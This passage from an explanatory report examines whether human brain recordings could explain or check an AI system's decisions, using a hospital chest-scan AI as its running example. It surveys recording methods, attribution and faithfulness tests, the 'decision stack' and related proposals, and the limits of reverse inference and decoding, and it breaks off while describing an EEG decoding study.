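# Using Human Brain Measurements to Explain or Check AI Decisions

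## Brain measurements and explanations of AI decisions

Neuroscientists can record human brain activity, usually from outside the skull. Some researchers propose using these recordings to explain why an AI system produced a particular output, to test an existing explanation, or to catch the system's mistakes. The idea combines neuroscience with explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people.

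Suppose a hospital's AI system flags a chest scan as abnormal, and a radiologist reads the same scan while wearing a cap of sensors that records brain activity. Asking for the radiologist's opinion would cost far less than making the recording, so the question is what the recording could add.

Brain measurements might reveal something about a radiologist's decision that the radiologist does not know. Radiologists miss abnormalities that are obvious in retrospect, and often cannot say how it happened. In *Neurocognitive Mechanism of Perceptual Errors in Radiologists*, Bruno, Krupinski and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause in two brain networks that are normally active at different times, one linked to inward thought and the other to outside tasks. While in a brain scanner, six radiologists searched for a letter T among many Ls. Their miss rate was about 30% when both networks were active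 together and about 11% otherwise. In 13 of the 28 misses, an eye tracker showed that they had looked straight at the T.

This was a pilot study with artificial tasks and groups of six to ten people, and some of its figures seem inconsistent. In another task, the team reported that participants spent 24–35% of the time in the error-prone state, but also counted about 8.5 episodes per fifteen minutes, most lasting 2 to 4 seconds. Those episodes would take up only roughly 3% of the time, unless a few lasted much longer. Even if the effect holds, it would help in judging how far to trust a radiologist who calls the flagged scan normal, but wouldn't explain why the AI flagged it.

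A radiologist's own reasons are hard to identify too. In *How Doctors Generate Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Melo, Scarpin and colleagues (2011) scanned the brains of 25 radiologists as they named lesions on chest X-rays and also drawings of animals pasted into the X-rays. The overall pattern of activity was remarkably similar for both. Two areas were more active for lesions, but that difference vanished once the researchers accounted for how many alternative words had come to mind. Averages like these show that a person was recognising and naming something, but not which features of a shadow led them to call it pneumonia.

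More brain activity also does not mean more expertise. *Functional, anatomical and diffusion tensor MRI study of radiology expertise* found that radiologists chose the right diagnosis out of three 57% of the time, compared with 33% for other people, but no region of the radiologists' brains was more active.

### What the recording methods sense

Neurons signal with electrical currents, and active neurons draw in oxygen-rich blood. The common methods sense one or the other.

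Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. These come mostly from cells that lie side by side in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so that their tiny currents add up. According to *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026), a response visible on the scalp takes millions of synapses. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field of the same currents. Bone distorts this field less than it distorts the voltages, so MEG locates activity better, though it largely misses currents that point straight out towards the skull. With both methods, many different arrangements of sources inside the head would produce the same readings, so analysts have to add assumptions to choose among them.

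Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. Active brain tissue receives more fresh blood than it needs, and oxygen changes how blood behaves in the scanner's magnetic field. The signal peaks 6 to 8 seconds after the neurons fire. The radiologists in the X-ray study named a lesion in 1.33 seconds on average, so the decision was over before the signal peaked.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the scalp and estimates the same oxygen changes from the light that comes back. The equipment is portable, and Bruno's team used it on nine radiologists during their ordinary work. fNIRS becomes less sensitive beyond 1.5 to 2 centimetres beneath the skull, so it cannot measure deep brain structures.

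Surgeons can also place electrodes inside the skull, either on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, ECoG) or deep within it (stereo-EEG). *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 update for clinicians, estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio there is about 100 times higher than on the scalp. The finest electrodes can record a single neuron. But only patients have these implants, typically people with severe epilepsy, and doctors choose the locations based on medical need. The method is therefore not an option for healthy experts, such as radiologists, whose brain signals might be used to check an AI.

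Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, give these typical resolutions:

| Method | Senses | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
| MEG | Magnetic field outside the head | Under a centimetre | Milliseconds |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, in a scanner | Millimetres | Seconds |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen, by infrared light | Centimetres | About a tenth of a second |
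| ECoG, stereo-EEG | Voltage on or in the brain | Millimetres | Under a millisecond |

The fNIRS figure describes the instrument. The blood itself still takes seconds to respond.

### Why one trial is noisy

A trial is one presentation of a stimulus, such as one scan, and the response to it. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical brain signals in EEG measure 5 to 20 microvolts, while blinks and muscle activity often reach 50 to 100. Unrelated brain activity can also obscure the response, so researchers repeat the trial and average the results.

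The recording on trial *i* can be written as *y*ᵢ = *s* + *n*ᵢ, where *s* is the response of interest and *n*ᵢ is random noise with a typical size of σ. Averaging *N* trials leaves *s* unchanged and reduces the noise to σ/√*N*. If the response is 5 microvolts and the noise is 20, the noise is four times the response on one trial. Averaging 64 trials reduces it to 2.5 microvolts, half the response, and halving it again would take 256 trials in total. Surgical teams that monitor nerve responses during operations may start with perhaps 300 trials per average, according to *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring*, a professional position statement.

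*Estimating the Event-Related Potential from Few EEG Trials* (Nørskov, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites recommendations of at least 30 trials for early brain responses and more than 60 for some later ones. Responses to errors can need only six to eight trials in carefully controlled tasks under favourable conditions.

Averaging works only if the brain responds in the same way every time. *Brain responses vary in duration-modeling strategies and challenges* (Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger, 2025) shows that if people take longer over one kind of image than another, averaging can produce differences in the brain response that come purely from the timing. Averaging also fails to remove noise that occurs at the same point after each stimulus. For example, if a radiologist blinks after every scan, the average will include the signal from the blink. In fMRI, experiments that show thousands of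 images can repeat each one only a few times, which leaves few responses to average. The software in *Improving the accuracy of single-trial fMRI response estimates using GLMsingle* makes estimates of the response on each trial more reliable.

This is a problem for the hospital, which wants to know about one decision on one scan. The radiologist reads the scan once, and their response to a second showing would be different because they would remember it. Nørskov and colleagues trained a neural network that estimates the average response from a few trials much better than plain averaging does, even for people it was not trained on. But the network relies on what it learned from other people's recordings, so it is poorly suited to finding what was unusual about this radiologist and this scan.

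### Internal states and attribution

The AI system is far easier to record. A typical system for reading scans is a neural network, which takes in the image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Its first layer multiplies those numbers by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums. The result is a new list, which goes to the next layer. Layer *k* produces the list *h*ₖ = *f*(*W*ₖ*h*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ), where *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ hold numbers set during training and *f* is the simple function. The last layer produces a score, such as 0.93 for "abnormal". The lists in between are the model's internal states.

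Anyone with full access to the model can copy every internal state exactly, run the scan again, or change one number and see whether the flag disappears. Nobody can do this with a radiologist. But a layer may hold thousands of numbers, and none is labeled "nodule" or "rib".

Attribution scores the parts of the input rather than examining the model's internal states. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives an example from lending, in which an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. For a scan, the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the image. One well-known method, LIME, blanks out patches of the image in many combinations, records the model's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weight on each patch is its attribution. A related kind of explanation, the counterfactual, states what change to the input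 would have reversed the decision.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's decision, but often not what the model responded to there. If the map highlights the top of the left lung on a chest X-ray, the model may have responded to a nodule, a crossing of ribs or a flaw in the image. The map would look much the same in each case.

### Explaining, checking and justifying

Explaining the flag means stating what in the scan and in the model's processing produced it, while checking the flag means testing whether it is right or whether the system reached it on acceptable grounds. Either can succeed without the other. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer along with an explanation that accurately reflects how it reached that answer. A second radiologist or a biopsy can also confirm the flag without showing what produced it.

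Suppose the system flags the scan because of a printed label in the corner that a ward for very sick patients puts on its images. The patient does have a tumour, so the flag is correct, but the label is an unacceptable reason for it. Checking only the answer would never reveal this.

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) and lists LIME among the early methods whose results were often plausible without being faithful. For example, a heat map centred on a real tumour could convince a radiologist, but it would be unfaithful if the model had actually used a label in the corner of the image.

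Researchers test faithfulness in several ways:

- Remove the parts that the explanation marks as important and see whether the model's confidence drops. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes tests of this kind.
- Give an observer the explanation and see whether it helps them predict the model's output on similar inputs, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes.
- Scramble the model's weights. If the method still produces the same explanation, it was never about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites this result in arguing that a real check must be able to refute an explanation.

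These tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary by task or model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem for that reason. Still, all the listed tests involve the model's behaviour, whereas a brain recording of a radiologist looking at a heat map does not. The recording might measure the map's plausibility, meaning whether the radiologist finds it convincing.

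Justifying a decision is different from explaining how the system reached it. Górski distinguishes a system's internal logic from reasons based on legal, procedural and social norms, and argues that a rejected borrower needs the latter. For the chest scan, a justification might be that the hospital's guidelines call for follow-up on a growth of this size and shape. That justification can be sound even if no similar reasoning took place in the model. Similarly, a radiologist's written report justifies the diagnosis but may not describe how the radiologist arrived at it.

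### Four kinds of work with one vocabulary

A search for "neuroscience and explainable AI" mostly turns up research on how to explain AI systems that read brain data, which is a different question. *Advances in explainable analysis methods for cognitive and computational neuroscience* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces nine papers from this area. In one of them, a program sorts responses in sleep recordings, and maps show how much each electrode contributed to the result. The brain recording is the input, in place of the chest scan, and the explanation comes from ordinary attribution.

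Other researchers apply the methods of neuroscience to artificial networks without recording from human brains. They switch off part of a network to see what changes, much as a neurologist studies the effects of a brain injury, or they search for the images that most strongly activate a single unit. These methods can explain a great deal about a model.

Some neural networks have designs modeled on the brain. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, includes the convolutional networks behind much image recognition in this group. Similarity in design does not explain any particular output. Donoso's proposal is more relevant here because it would use brain recordings to train existing models, but it aims to improve their performance.

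This report is about using human brain data to explain or check an AI system's decisions. Work fits this subject if someone measures a person's brain to learn something about a machine's output.

### Three roles for brain data

In the proposals, brain data can serve as a standard for comparison. Researchers show the same inputs to people and to a model, then compute a similarity score that measures how well the model's internal states match the brain activity. For the hospital's system, a high score might suggest that it processes chest scans somewhat as radiologists do. Zhang and colleagues, who study language, consider a good match evidence that a model captures features relevant to human processing, but they think stronger claims about mechanism need further evidence, including causal evidence.

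Brain data can also help researchers name a model's internal states, which come without labels. A researcher might look for a pattern in the model that rises and falls with a brain response whose meaning is already known, and give it the same name. The name is only as reliable as the interpretation of the brain response, and the X-ray study showed how similar two different tasks can look in a scanner.

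Brain measurements can also be used to flag AI mistakes. While a radiologist watches the AI's decisions, EEG equipment detects the brief brain response that follows when a person notices a mistake. This method doesn't require the model to resemble the brain, but it can only catch mistakes the radiologist notices, so it will miss a tumour that both the radiologist and the AI overlook.

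## The proposals and the argument they share

Most proposals for explaining AI with the help of neuroscience apply an idea or method from the field to the AI system itself, without recording anyone's brain. Those that do call for recordings have produced few results so far.

In one of the earliest discussions, *Brain imaging and artificial intelligence*, Maoz and Linstead (2019) were puzzled that people let other people make important financial and moral decisions for them but trust AI much less, even though human decisions suffer from known biases and nobody clearly understands how the brain produces them. They doubted that future brain imaging would explain how the brain makes decisions. People already struggle to work out how a large artificial neural network reaches a decision, and large-scale recordings of a real brain would probably be even harder to understand.

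If they are right, using a radiologist's brain to explain the hospital's AI would mean explaining one opaque system with a more opaque one. But someone can use a brain signal without understanding the whole brain. One response with a well-established meaning might be enough.

### The decision stack

A group at George Mason University in Virginia made a more hopeful proposal the same year. Olds, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI*, introduced the "decision stack", and Khan, Nayebpour and colleagues (2022), in an article also called *Explainable AI*, developed it further. The word "stack" comes from computing, where it means a set of layers that pass information to each other. The group describes a human decision in three layers:

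- At the bottom is a cell assembly, a set of roughly 1,000 neurons out of the brain's 100 billion. These neurons fire together and represent a perception, a concept, a memory or a decision. Neuroscientists call the assembly behind a single memory an engram.
- In the middle are larger structures, such as areas of the cortex. The assembly activates them through short and long connections.
- At the top is the whole person, whose thoughts and behaviour result from that activity.

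Influence flows mainly upwards, with some feedback from the higher layers to the lower ones.

The main evidence comes from mice. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons respond to light, so researchers can switch them on and off. Researchers have made a mouse lose a memory by switching off one engram, and have then brought the memory back. Olds and colleagues took this as proof that the bottom layer connects to the top, and that animal decisions are fully explainable. They argued that human decisions should also be explainable, from memory traces up to behaviour, if brain imaging from outside the skull could pick out engrams. They estimated that the images are about 1,000 times coarser than the neural code in both space and time.

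Even perfect imaging would leave a gap between recalling a memory and making a decision. Khan and colleagues bridge it by treating memory as a case of decision-making, on the grounds that every decision requires a memory. But if someone could switch off a radiologist's memory of what pneumonia looks like, the radiologist would no longer diagnose pneumonia on any scan. This would show that the diagnosis depended on the memory, but not which shadow on a particular scan had prompted it.

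The group also compares brains with ordinary computer programs. A program has a stack too: readable source code, the machine code made from it, and the transistors that run it. When a web browser freezes, an engineer usually finds the fault in the source code, without having to inspect billions of transistors. A neural network has no equivalent of readable source code for its decisions, because each decision is spread across many nodes, the network's simple units. The group therefore turns to the mouse experiments for a method.

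Their AI stack has the nodes of one or more learning algorithms at the bottom, stores of data in the middle, and at the top a "decision engine" that reads out the result. To explain a decision, an investigator would:

1. Record every node while the system makes the decision.
2. Label the nodes that were active.
3. Run the same case again with those nodes switched off.
4. See whether the decision reverses.

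The group defines the explanation as the result of this test. For the hospital, the explanation would be a set of nodes without which the AI no longer flags the chest scan.

The test's logic comes from neuroscience, but it uses no human brain recordings. Khan and colleagues wanted an explanation that would hold up in court or in a policy dispute, whether or not users found it satisfying. The test is promising in that respect because intervening on the model can provide evidence of faithfulness, which a survey of user satisfaction cannot.

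It would need more controls than they describe, though. The mouse experiments are persuasive because researchers switch off the cells for one memory and leave the others working. If an investigator switched off every active node in the hospital's AI, the flag might disappear only because the AI could no longer process any scan. The investigator would have to show that the AI's decisions on other scans stayed the same.

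A failure to reverse the decision would be ambiguous too. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, points out that networks often contain redundant mechanisms, so switching off the units involved in a behaviour may not remove it. Most units in large language models also respond to several unrelated concepts. Estimates of the share that respond to just one range from 0% to 35%, depending on the model and the criterion. Khan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a node may take part in many decisions and that a labelled node may not be crucial to the one in question.

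Even if the proposal succeeded, it would give the radiologist a list of nodes without showing whether those nodes respond to a nodule or to the label printed in the corner of the image. Khan and colleagues left tests on real data to future research.

### Treating the network as a brain

Germany's CogXAI project set out to apply the methods of brain research to artificial neural networks on a larger scale. Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg's *Computer scientists use brain research methods for a better understanding of AI* (2020) announced the three-year project, led by the computer scientist Sebastian Stober and funded with more than a million euros from the federal research ministry. The team planned to take measurements from the artificial network and look for regions that handle particular functions, much as researchers do with brain scans. They also hoped to find malfunctioning artificial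 neurons early enough to correct them during training.

Stober's laboratory had already been working on this. EEG researchers often draw a map of the head from above, coloured by the strength of the signal at each point. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) made similar maps of artificial neural networks, including one that recognises handwritten digits. They averaged each neuron's activity over all the images of one digit, then subtracted its average over all ten digits. Software placed neurons with similar activity close together on a flat map. Red areas were more active for that digit than on average, and blue areas were less active.

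Such maps let people compare groups of inputs at a glance. Krug and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some clothing images to show how the maps could help trace a model's apparent mistakes to bad labels. The maps are useful for finding systematic faults, but they don't explain a decision about a single image because they average over hundreds.

The resemblance to EEG also has limits. Electrodes have fixed positions on the head, but most artificial networks have no natural layout, so software has to assign one. Krug and colleagues tried eleven ways of doing this. One of them left gaps between the neurons, which enlarged the red area and wrongly suggested that most neurons were highly active. In an earlier attempt with a speech-recognition model, *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019), features remained scattered over too many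 regions. The researchers also looked for the input that best activated each region, but could not interpret the resulting patterns. The laboratory has continued with this approach, and Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg's *Explainable AI* page lists a 2024 doctoral thesis on it.

A collection of seven papers from 2021 also mostly borrowed from biology. Its editors, who included Olds, summarised the papers in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (Krichmar, Olds and colleagues, 2021). Two presented models of how rodents find their way around. In one, a robot built a map that people could inspect, though the researchers had not designed the system for explainability. Another described an artificial network whose neurons form assemblies like those thought to exist in the brain. A review argued that robots with brain-like controllers are easier to explain than animals, because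 researchers have full access to the controller while the robot acts. As the editors describe them, none of the papers used a recording of a person's brain to explain an AI's decision.

### Training on how people decide

Mineault and colleagues evaluated eight broad approaches, two of which are relevant here. One is to examine AI systems with the methods of neuroscience, as the Magdeburg group did. This could help auditors find undesirable behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. But neuroscientists designed many of their tools for noisy, partial recordings, which AI researchers don't have to deal with. Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI researchers may already have adopted many of the useful ideas.

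The other approach does use human brain recordings. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, normally rewards the model for giving the answers that people give. A model can learn to do this by a shortcut, such as relying on the printed label. Mineault and colleagues consider also fine-tuning models to match people's brain activity, which they think reflects the process behind a decision as well as the outcome.

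They expect brain data to be most valuable where behaviour reveals too little. People find it hard to label moral judgements, and a driver who swerves to avoid an accident may be unable to explain how they did it. Someone's intentions may also differ from what their behaviour suggests.

The results so far are mixed. In one experiment, fine-tuning speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories made the models better at tasks that depend on meaning, such as identifying a sentence's type. Other researchers found no benefit from fine-tuning language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data. Still, the experiment that found a benefit didn't record people making decisions, which is the case that matters for explanations.

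Another obstacle is how little information researchers can extract per second from non-invasive brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues compare sources of data in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts a limit of about 10 on many other kinds of behaviour. In the studies they surveyed, researchers extracted about 7 bits per second from fMRI and less than 0.1 from fNIRS. EEG gave 1.3 in a free-spelling task and almost 17 in tasks that use flickering targets, but the flickering-target tasks are less relevant to training an AI.

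Mineault and colleagues conclude that brain recordings are worthwhile only if they provide information that behaviour cannot, or provide the same information more cheaply. The hospital's recording of a radiologist would have to meet the same standard.

### Two plans from 2026

In June 2026 a team from Lancaster University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *XAI2Brain*, which proposes using explanation methods to link AI systems and the human mind. The team looks for correspondences at three levels: what a system represents, how it processes those representations, and how it interacts with people. They describe their proposal as a conceptual framework rather than a deployable system, and they present no new data.

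The team says that an artificial network and a brain may correspond in function and in the information they carry, but that their representations are not equivalent. They also warn that current methods for examining a network's internal workings can give unstable results, and that the features these methods find may not have caused the output.

*XAI2Brain* mainly borrows ideas from neuroscience, but it also recommends "neuroscientific validation" to make sure that explanations fit human cognitive processes. This validation could make explanations easier to understand, but it wouldn't make them faithful.

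The second plan depends on brain recordings. Foresight Institute's *Neuro-Alignment Gauge* (2026) describes a project by Ninon Lizé Masclef, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab and the University of Oxford. Masclef plans to train a large model to decode brain activity and to use it as a biological standard for AI systems. The Gauge would measure the "cognitive distance" between an AI system and human imagination by comparing how each arranges its representations. For example, the distance would increase if a person's brain responded similarly to a wolf and a husky but the AI represented them very differently.

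No results from the Gauge appear to have been published by early December 2026, but Masclef's related work on MIT Media Lab's *MindSpace3D* gives some idea of what decoding can do. People in virtual reality watched rotating objects from six categories while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG. The decoder identified the category with up to 68% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing if the categories were equally common. It also estimated the object's angle with an average error of about 10 or 11 degrees.

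Those people were looking at objects, however, whereas the Gauge concerns imagined ones. Mental images are harder to decode because the brain signal is much weaker relative to the noise, and the early visual areas represent them in less detail. The decoder is also an AI model that makes errors, so a large distance could mean either that the AI differs from people or that the decoder decoded their brain activity incorrectly. Even an accurate measurement of how someone imagines a wolf would not show how they decide that an animal in a photograph is a wolf.

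### The argument in steps

None of these works sets out a complete argument for using brain recordings to explain an AI's decision. Put together, their assumptions suggest the following:

1. Brain measurements show what a person's decision on a case rests on.
2. The AI's processing of the same case corresponds to the person's in the respects that matter.
3. So the person's reasons are also the AI's reasons. If the two do not correspond, the mismatch shows that the AI decides on other grounds.

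The first two steps are premises and the third is the conclusion, which has one version for explaining decisions and another for checking them.

Suppose a brain recording could show that a radiologist called a chest scan abnormal because of a nodule in the left lung. Suppose also that an AI processed the same scan in a corresponding way. It would then be reasonable to conclude that the AI flagged the scan because of the nodule. This conclusion needs both premises, because the recording identifies the radiologist's reason and the corresponding processing is the basis for attributing that reason to the AI.

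The second premise is hard to establish without already having an explanation. The radiologist and the AI will be alike in some respects and different in others, and the explanation is supposed to identify which of these produced the AI's decision. Researchers could try to get around this by using test scans on which they already know what the AI relies on, perhaps from removing one feature at a time. If the AI corresponded to radiologists in the right respects on those scans, they might infer that it does so on new ones. That inference would be weakest for unusual scans, where the hospital most needs an explanation.

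Brain measurements could also be used to check an AI's decision. If the AI had relied on the printed label, its processing should differ from the radiologist's, and the mismatch could serve as a warning. Checking relies on the first premise but doesn't require the AI to resemble the radiologist. It also requires a comparison reliable enough that a mismatch reflects a real difference in grounds rather than noise.

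It also needs an assumption about whose grounds are acceptable. A mismatch is at most a reason to investigate, because the AI's "other grounds" may be good ones. The AI might have found a real sign of disease that radiologists have never learned to use, in which case the mismatch would count against it unfairly. The AI and the radiologist will also match if they share a bad habit.

Both premises are disputed because a brain signal can accompany a decision without showing why the person made it, and a model's internal states can match brain activity for reasons unrelated to the model's decisions.

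### Which proposals depend on it

Most of the proposals need only part of the argument, and several need none of it.

| Proposal | What it uses | What it needs from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Decision stack (Khan and colleagues) | An analogy with memory experiments in mice | Nothing |
| Activation maps (Krug and colleagues) | A method for displaying EEG | Nothing |
| Examining AI with neuroscience methods (Mineault and colleagues) | Methods | Nothing |
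| Fine-tuning on brain data (Mineault and colleagues) | Human brain recordings | Premise 1; the training is meant to make premise 2 true |
| *XAI2Brain* | Mostly ideas | Premise 2, limited to function and information; premise 1 if brain data are to validate explanations |
| Neuro-Alignment Gauge (Foresight Institute) | Human brain recordings | Premise 1, applied to imagination; the mismatch version of step 3 |
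| A person watching the AI, as an alarm | Human brain recordings | Neither premise 2 nor step 3 |

Khan and colleagues say so much about explaining human decisions because they use the brain as encouragement, to show that a complicated network can have explainable decisions. The decision stack does not depend on the first premise. If human decisions turned out to be unexplainable, an investigator could still switch off nodes in the hospital's AI and see what happened.

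Fine-tuning is meant to make the second premise true by training an AI to process cases as people do, whereas the other proposals depend on finding out whether it already does. Successful training would not be enough to prove the premise, because a model could learn to predict brain activity in one part of the network and make its decisions in another.

The alarm needs the least. The hospital can send a scan for a second opinion without knowing why the radiologist objected. The radiologist's brain response to mistakes only has to be more likely when the AI is wrong than when it is right:

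P(response | AI wrong) > P(response | AI right)

The alarm is more useful when the difference is larger. It can't explain the AI's mistake, but using it doesn't require attributing a person's reasons to a machine.

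## Whether brain signals show why a person decided

The argument for using recordings of a person's brain to explain an AI's decision assumes that the recordings can show what the person based their own decision on.

### Reasons, causes and correlates

A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision. An irregular edge on a shadow is a reason to call a scan abnormal. A cause is whatever brought the decision about, whether or not it counts in the decision's favour. For example, a radiologist who has just seen five tumours in a row may be more likely to call the next scan abnormal. The run of tumours would then be a cause but not a reason. A correlate only accompanies the decision. If abnormal scans tend to be harder to read, a brain signal of effort will be stronger when radiologists call scans abnormal, even if effort doesn't affect what they decide.

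People can also have a reason without acting on it. Suppose the radiologist sees the irregular edge and knows that the patient has smoked for forty years. Both are reasons to answer "abnormal", but perhaps only the smoking history affected the decision. In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were then convinced that reasons could not be causes, and Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant, though some philosophers still hold that a reason explains an action by showing how the action made sense to the person.

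If Davidson was right, it makes sense to look for reasons among the causes in a person's brain, but a cause can be described without stating the reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of Jack waking Jill by stomping around a room. "Jack's walking in the room" may refer to the same event as "Jack's stomping in the room", but only the second description explains why Jill woke up. Similarly, "these neurons fired" and "the radiologist noticed an irregular edge" might describe the same event, but only the second gives a reason for the diagnosis, so someone has to translate the first into the second.

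Davidson thought that no strict laws could govern this translation. We work out what people believe partly by asking what would be reasonable given their other beliefs and desires, and physics has no equivalent of that. His view allows looser regularities, so it doesn't rule out reading reasons from brain recordings with some margin of error. But a regularity might hold only by coincidence. If the only red things in a room are tomatoes and cherries, every red thing there is edible, but painting a green book red would not make it edible. Researchers who link a brain signal to a reason have to show that the link would hold for new people, new scans and changed circumstances.

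### Inferring a mental process from an active area

Brain-imaging experiments usually start with a mental process. Researchers give people a task that involves it and see which areas become active. Reverse inference goes the other way: an area is active, other studies found it active during a certain process, so the person must be engaged in that process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that this reasoning is valid only if nothing else activates the area. Otherwise the activity is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

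P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Here P(process) is the prior, or how likely the process seemed before anyone looked at the brain. P(activity) is the overall chance of seeing the activity, whether or not the process occurred.

Suppose a brain area is active in 80% of tasks that involve a mental process and in 40% of tasks that don't. If the prior probability that the process is present is 50%, activity raises it to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. If the prior is 20%, activity raises it only to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33%, so the process is still probably absent. In both cases the odds double, because the area is twice as likely to be active when the process is present as when it is absent. This ratio, here 2, is called the Bayes factor.

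Poldrack estimated the ratio for Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe involved in language, using a database of 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions from 749 papers. The area was active in 19% of the comparisons that concerned language and 8% of the others. The Bayes factor was 2.3, so activity in the area would raise the probability that a comparison concerned language from a prior of 50% to 69%. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide, compared with 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

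"Language" is also a very broad category. The hospital would want to know whether the radiologist relied on the edge of the shadow or the smoking history, but no known brain area is specific to either. Imaging can provide better evidence of broader processes, such as recognising a shape, but anyone watching a radiologist read a scan already knows they are happening.

In 2011 *The New York Times* published an article arguing that people literally love their iPhones, based partly on activity in a brain region called the insula. Poldrack replied in a letter signed by 44 other neuroscientists that insula activity could reflect several psychological processes, and that studies of decision-making link it more often with negative emotions than positive ones.

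One way to avoid the problem is "forward inference", which Henson (2006) described in a companion to Poldrack's article. It uses qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to choose between competing theories. If two theories disagree about whether radiologists recognise lesions in the same way as everyday objects, a clear difference in brain activity would favour one of them. But it would not show why a radiologist made a particular diagnosis, because it is evidence about how radiologists generally work.

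### Decoding whole patterns

Many researchers now use decoders, which are programs trained to identify what someone is seeing or doing from a whole pattern of brain activity. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The simplest decoders give each voxel a weight, add up the weighted activity and compare the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights using some of the trials and test the decoder on the rest.

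Patterns of brain activity can contain information that is lost in averaging. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes an experiment that could still distinguish people's responses to faces after leaving out the brain area thought to specialise in faces. A decoder can also provide stronger evidence than a single active area. If it detects a process in 90% of the trials that involve it and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others, a detection has a Bayes factor of 9, which raises a prior probability of 20% to 69%.

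That calculation assumes that the decoder is equally accurate in the new setting. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* observed in 2017 that decoders were often accurate on narrow tasks, but that little evidence showed they worked in new laboratories, with new experimental designs or on new groups of people. Decoding is still a form of reverse inference. As *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out, a pattern found in anxious people shows that someone is anxious only if other mental states don't produce it too.

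Ritchie and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a decoder may succeed by using differences in brain activity that the brain itself never uses. This challenges the common assumption that if researchers can decode information from a brain area, the area probably represents that information.

For example, most neurons in V5, an area specialised for motion, respond to particular directions of movement, while fewer than half the neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI experiment, decoders were 86% accurate with data from V1 and only 65% with data from V5. One explanation is that V1 responds more strongly to some directions than others, and that this bias happens to show up at the scale of voxels. Someone who trusted the decoder would conclude that V1 mattered more for judging motion.

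Successfully decoding information from brain signals also doesn't show which code the brain uses to represent it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This is possible because each decimal number corresponds to one binary number, so a decoder can learn to convert between them.

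Examining a decoder's weights may not show why a person decided, because a map of the weights can highlight places that had nothing to do with the decision. *Explainable AI in Neuro-Imaging*, a 2020 talk abstract from the US National Institute of Mental Health, explains that a decoder may give a large weight to a voxel that carries little information by itself, because the voxel helps cancel noise in the others.

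Failing to decode something from brain activity is also weak evidence that it is absent. In monkeys, researchers have recorded from neurons that clearly distinguish one individual's face from another's, but a decoder using fMRI data from the same areas could not tell the faces apart. So the radiologist might have relied on the printed label even if a decoder found no trace of it in their brain activity.

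Linking a brain signal to behaviour gives stronger evidence that the person used the information in it. In one experiment, people had to tell shapes apart while in a scanner. Researchers could decode the shape from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, only when the answer was correct. This suggests that people were using the information in the later area. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence valuable but insufficient, because information in one area can correlate with the information that the brain uses in another.

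### A decoder that exploited the order of the images

Decoders can also succeed because of how researchers arranged the experiment. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato and colleagues reported identifying what kind of object someone was looking at from less than half a second of EEG. Six people viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 for each of 40 kinds of object. The decoder was correct 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing and 29% for the best earlier result they cited.

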